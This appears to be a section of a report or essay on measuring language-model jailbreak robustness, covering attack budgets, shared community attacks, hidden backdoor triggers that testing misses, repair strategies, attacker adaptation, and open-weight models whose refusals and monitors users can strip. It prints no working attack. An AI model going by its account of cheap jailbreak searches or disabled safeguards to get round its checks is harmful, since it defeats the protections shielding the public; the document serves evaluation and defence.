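A developer can report results for many attack budgets instead of choosing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this with automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. For a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The tests leave out the classifiers and other protections used in deployment, so they measure only one layer of defence.

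Suppose each attack independently has a 0.1% chance of success. The model then passes 99.9% of the time with a budget of one attack, 37% with 1,000, and 0.7% with 5,000. With one attack, the failure rate is an expected risk over the attacks that this attacker makes. As the budget grows, the failure rate approaches 1 if the attacker has any chance of success. This resembles worst-case risk, which depends only on whether a failure exists. Changing the budget therefore moves the measure between expected and worst-case risk, and a reader can choose the value that fits the attacker they have in mind. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker learns from refusals, so a developer has to measure the failure rate at each budget instead of calculating it from a single rate.

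When attackers share their results, the relevant budget is the community's rather than any individual's. If a thousand people each spend $20 on a search and publish whatever they find, together they have spent $20,000. One success gives all of them a working attack, including those who could never have paid for the whole search, and once it is published, anyone else can copy it.

All of this works for a secret trigger only if the developer knows that someone may have planted one. An outsider would need around 10^39 attempts on average to guess a trigger of 20 random characters, so tests with any realistic budget will miss it. The developer could estimate the probability q that an attacker has a trigger and add a separate term for the harm that attacker would cause. But q depends on who could tamper with the training data, which can't be determined from the input's complexity.

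### Repairs and the attackers' response

If failures are equally harmful, Burden and colleagues' approach is to repair the simplest first. Suppose a model has three such failures: a 40-bit phrase, a published jailbreak of 900 bits, and a random-looking string of 1,314 bits that takes a million runs of the model to find. On a fixed machine without the published text, repairing the phrase reduces universal risk by a factor of 2^860, but attackers who know the published jailbreak can still use it. Ranking the failures by how much computation an attacker needs to find them would put the published jailbreak near the top. Once it and the phrase were repaired, an attacker would need a million runs to find the remaining failure.

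When attackers use the cheapest failure that remains, fixing it helps only as much as it raises the cost of finding the next one. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models it tested. Suppose one of these models has 300 that are equally easy to find, and finding the first by random search costs $58 on average. Removing one would raise that cost by about 19 cents, and the developer would have to remove all but one to raise it to $14,000. Fixing prompts one at a time is therefore a poor strategy, whether the developer starts with the simplest or the cheapest. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence, so a developer could remove many failures at once.

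Experts adapt their attacks. AISI's ten-minute attack used a known weakness, but its seven-hour attack on the later model needed a new one. After repeated successes against GPT-5.6, AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. Burden and colleagues also see signs of adaptation in their older data. They found that highly complex conversations were more common in both successful and failed attacks on safety-trained models, and they attribute this to testers trying more sophisticated strategies.

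Creo and colleagues found no such response among WildChat's users. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217), probably because of an update, but the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that attackers and defenders are not in an endless arms race. None of their 36 combinations of measure and conversation type followed a power law, which they interpret as a sign that complexity has a limit.

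The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A distribution with no upper limit need not follow a power law. The toxicity threshold would also miss one likely form of adaptation. If attackers switched from crude requests to polite ones, the study would record fewer jailbreaks, not more complex ones. The stable figures may describe casual users well, but we can learn little from them about skilled attackers or the people who copy them.

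Adaptation also makes old tests less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card cautions that OpenAI built these fixed tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. Half of the prompts come from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This can show whether an old failure has returned, but measuring how much effort an attack now takes requires a new search after every major repair. AISI's figure of six hours for GPT-5.5 predates several updates to the safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

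An attacker can also respond to a repair by switching models. FAR.AI expects someone whom one model refuses to try several others, so public safety depends heavily on the least protected capable model they can reach. Making one model harder to attack may therefore reduce the harm done with that model but barely change the total. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove such a model's tendency to refuse and turn off any separate monitors, and AISI points out that the developer can't patch a failure in copies it doesn't host.
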